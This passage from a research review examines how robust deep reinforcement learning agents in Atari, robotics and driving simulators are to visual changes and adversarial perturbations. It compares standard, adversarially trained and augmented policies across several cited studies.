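With the same lead, the second policy can withstand a worst-case change 2.5 times as large as the first can, but it is twice as sensitive to brightness. Its weights all have the same sign, so it responds to a broad pattern, which a change in brightness disturbs. Adversarial training could make a network more like the second policy, although nobody has tested whether this explains Korkmaz's result.

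Results from image classifiers offer some support. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that adversarial training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. Training with random noise produced the same kind of trade-off between robustness to high-frequency and low-frequency corruption.

The brightness result is limited evidence that standard policies generally tolerate an offset of 20. In JamesBond, that offset combined with slightly lower contrast reduced the standard policy's score by 91%. The ten runs behind each result could also be ten episodes played by one trained network, and networks trained in the same way may differ. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a more reliable design to compare four algorithms. It recolours parts of the screen in Breakout and tests ten trained agents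 for each algorithm at intervals throughout training.

The certificates for SA-DDQN and RADIAL cover only perturbations within a budget, and a shift, a rotation or an offset of 3.1 levels lies outside it. The two methods are therefore often defended, correctly, on the grounds that they were never claimed to be robust to rotation. But this does not excuse the brightness result, where the defended policies became more fragile than an undefended one, a harm that their certificates do not measure.

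Korkmaz's experiments show that resistance to small pixel changes does not carry over to ordinary image changes and can come with greater fragility to some of them. They do not establish that standard training gives more robust policies overall. A comparison of a few image changes is also too narrow to support Korkmaz's 2024 claim that the earlier results show certified adversarial training to "limit the generalization capabilities" of policies.

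### Evidence from changes in the content of a scene

Sun, Liu and colleagues independently compared standard and robustly trained policies outside the usual limit on pixel changes. The table gives average rewards when one version of their attack, which uses generated images, altered every frame. CAR-DQN trains against the largest error in the Q-values, and AirSim is a driving simulator.

| Policy | Freeway | Pong | AirSim |
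|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 1.2 | -21.0 | 9.8 |
| SA-DDQN | 19.4 | -21.0 | 5.4 |
| WocaR | 20.2 | -21.0 | 5.2 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | -20.8 | 0.9 |

Without an attack, the standard DQN scored 34.1 in Freeway, 21 in Pong and 40.3 in AirSim. Robust training helped considerably in Freeway, made no difference in Pong and was associated with lower rewards in AirSim. The attack uses the policy's own Q-values, so it differs from the ordinary changes Korkmaz tested. Still, these results fit neither the view that robust training helps against everything nor the view that it generally makes policies worse.

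### How widespread is the fragility?

Other groups have confirmed that agents trained by reinforcement learning often fail after minor visual changes. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games by editing the console's memory. Some variations recoloured objects, one moved the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels, and others made the game easier, such as by stopping all the cars in Freeway. Every type of agent they tested scored lower on the variations overall. Even IMPALA, the most resistant of the standard algorithms, lost more than half its performance in 10 of 15 games.

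About 130 people played the same 15 variations after practising the original games, and they improved in 13 of them. This is a more direct check than LPIPS because it measures whether a change interferes with human play. But part of the gap between people and agents reflects practice, since each person could learn during 15 minutes on the variation and the agents could not.

Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels were almost unaffected by new colours but still lost much of their reward when the game itself changed. One reason is that an agent may rely on the wrong cue. In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, so they miss the ball if the opponent stands still. Making a policy perfectly resistant to pixel changes would not remove this weakness.

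The size of a visual change does not reliably predict how much it harms an agent's performance. In one set of results from *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), a DQN agent scored about 7,040 points with one altered set of colours, but only 221 and 241 with two others. Atari agents usually see the game in greyscale, so a new colour probably matters only if it changes an object's brightness.

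In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) studied brightness more systematically. They trained 247 agents with PPO to point at or follow a target with a simulated arm, varying the shades of grey of the objects and background. Agents trained with black objects on a black background did best under those conditions and worst under any others, and in the pointing task even a minor change in brightness made them fail. Agents did better when the order of the shades stayed the same, so that an object darker than its surroundings remained darker.

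Selder and colleagues tentatively suggest that an agent trained on black backgrounds learns to treat every pixel above zero as an object. Any uniform brightening would then make the whole screen look like objects to the agent. Many Atari games also have large black areas, so the same shortcut might contribute to Korkmaz's brightness results, though it would not explain why adversarially trained policies were affected more.

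### Does augmentation help?

Korkmaz's policies learned from unaltered screens, on which a wall or a score display always occupies the same pixels, so they unsurprisingly perform worse when the screen is shifted. The obvious remedy is augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted, recoloured or otherwise altered images. Neither standard nor adversarial training used augmentation, so its absence cannot explain the differences between them, but it does limit what we can conclude from the high impacts about reinforcement learning in general.

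*DeGuV* (2025), a paper on robotic manipulation, notes that augmentation discourages overfitting to the training images but enlarges the range of observations, so the agent needs more experience. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) studies robot policies that take both images and instructions as input and are trained further with PPO. Reinforcement learning alone did not make these policies consistently more robust to visual changes. Augmentation worked best when only the critic, which estimates future reward, received the altered images, while altering the actor's images disrupted training. Earlier work on convolutional policies had reached the opposite conclusion.

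Augmentation often protects only against the kinds of change used in training. *REDACT* (2026) tested walking robots that use a depth camera. Training with either of two kinds of noise that disturb depth values across the whole image improved performance under both. But augmentation did not reliably protect against types of damage absent from training, and training with patches of missing data made one policy less robust to stray depth readings. More varied augmentation can protect image classifiers more broadly. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, which mixes many image operations, improved accuracy on nearly all the kinds of damage they tested, while training with noise alone helped with some and hurt with others.

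Policies trained with augmentation can still do badly when the type of image corruption keeps changing. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) switched between rain, snow, haze, blur, noise, low light and compression during an episode. Across eight simulated tasks, four methods that rely on augmentation averaged between 245 and 412 points. DreamerV3, without special protection, averaged 562 under the same corruptions and 769 on clean images. These methods use different learning algorithms, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of augmentation alone.

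Fang and colleagues instead repaired the images with a network that restores each frame and removes the background, which raised DreamerV3's average to 730. Part of that gain may come from removing the background, since this DreamerV3 had trained on images without one and the unrepaired frames included one. On six kinds of damage that were absent from the repair network's training data, the averages ranged from 536 to 744.

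### Robust training beyond pixel budgets

Adversarial training does not have to use a pixel budget, and versions without one have improved robustness to ordinary changes. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train two agents that each turn the same observation into their own internal representation. Each agent learns to keep its actions stable when its representation is replaced by the other's, while trying to make the same swap disrupt the other agent as much as possible. The perturbation is therefore the difference between two learned representations of one scene, which can involve features such as the background style.

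On Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, this improved performance on new levels, especially hard ones. Xie and Zhang also prove that

$$\text{reward on all levels}\ \ge\ \text{reward on training levels}-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}(1-M),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step and $M$ is the probability that a random level belongs to the training set. With $\gamma=0.99$, $r_{\max}=1$ and $M=0.5$, the last term is 100, as large as the highest total reward an agent could obtain. The experiments are thus better evidence than the bound. They count against any general claim that adversarial training harms generalisation, but they do not test SA-DDQN or RADIAL.

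*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies changes to the environment itself. In the cooking game Overcooked, its attack places a few onions or dishes on counters, or onions in a pot, before play begins. This greatly reduced the rewards of ordinary agents, and existing robust training methods were poorly suited to the problem. The paper's defense first trains the agent to act in altered kitchens much as it did in the original one, because an agent that receives no reward has no signal to learn from. The agent then continues reinforcement learning in both kinds of kitchen. The resulting agents performed better in altered kitchens and sometimes earned higher rewards in the original kitchen as well.

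None of these studies tests whether an augmented policy also resists optimised perturbations. There is little reason to expect it to, because augmentation samples changes at random, while an attacker searches for the rare ones that do harm. DP-DQN comes closest to protecting against both kinds of change. Sun, Liu and colleagues found that it still earned about 27 to 30 points in Freeway under PGD, a one-degree rotation and a one-pixel shift. However, their generated images, which the denoiser could not distinguish from real ones, cut its reward to 10.6.
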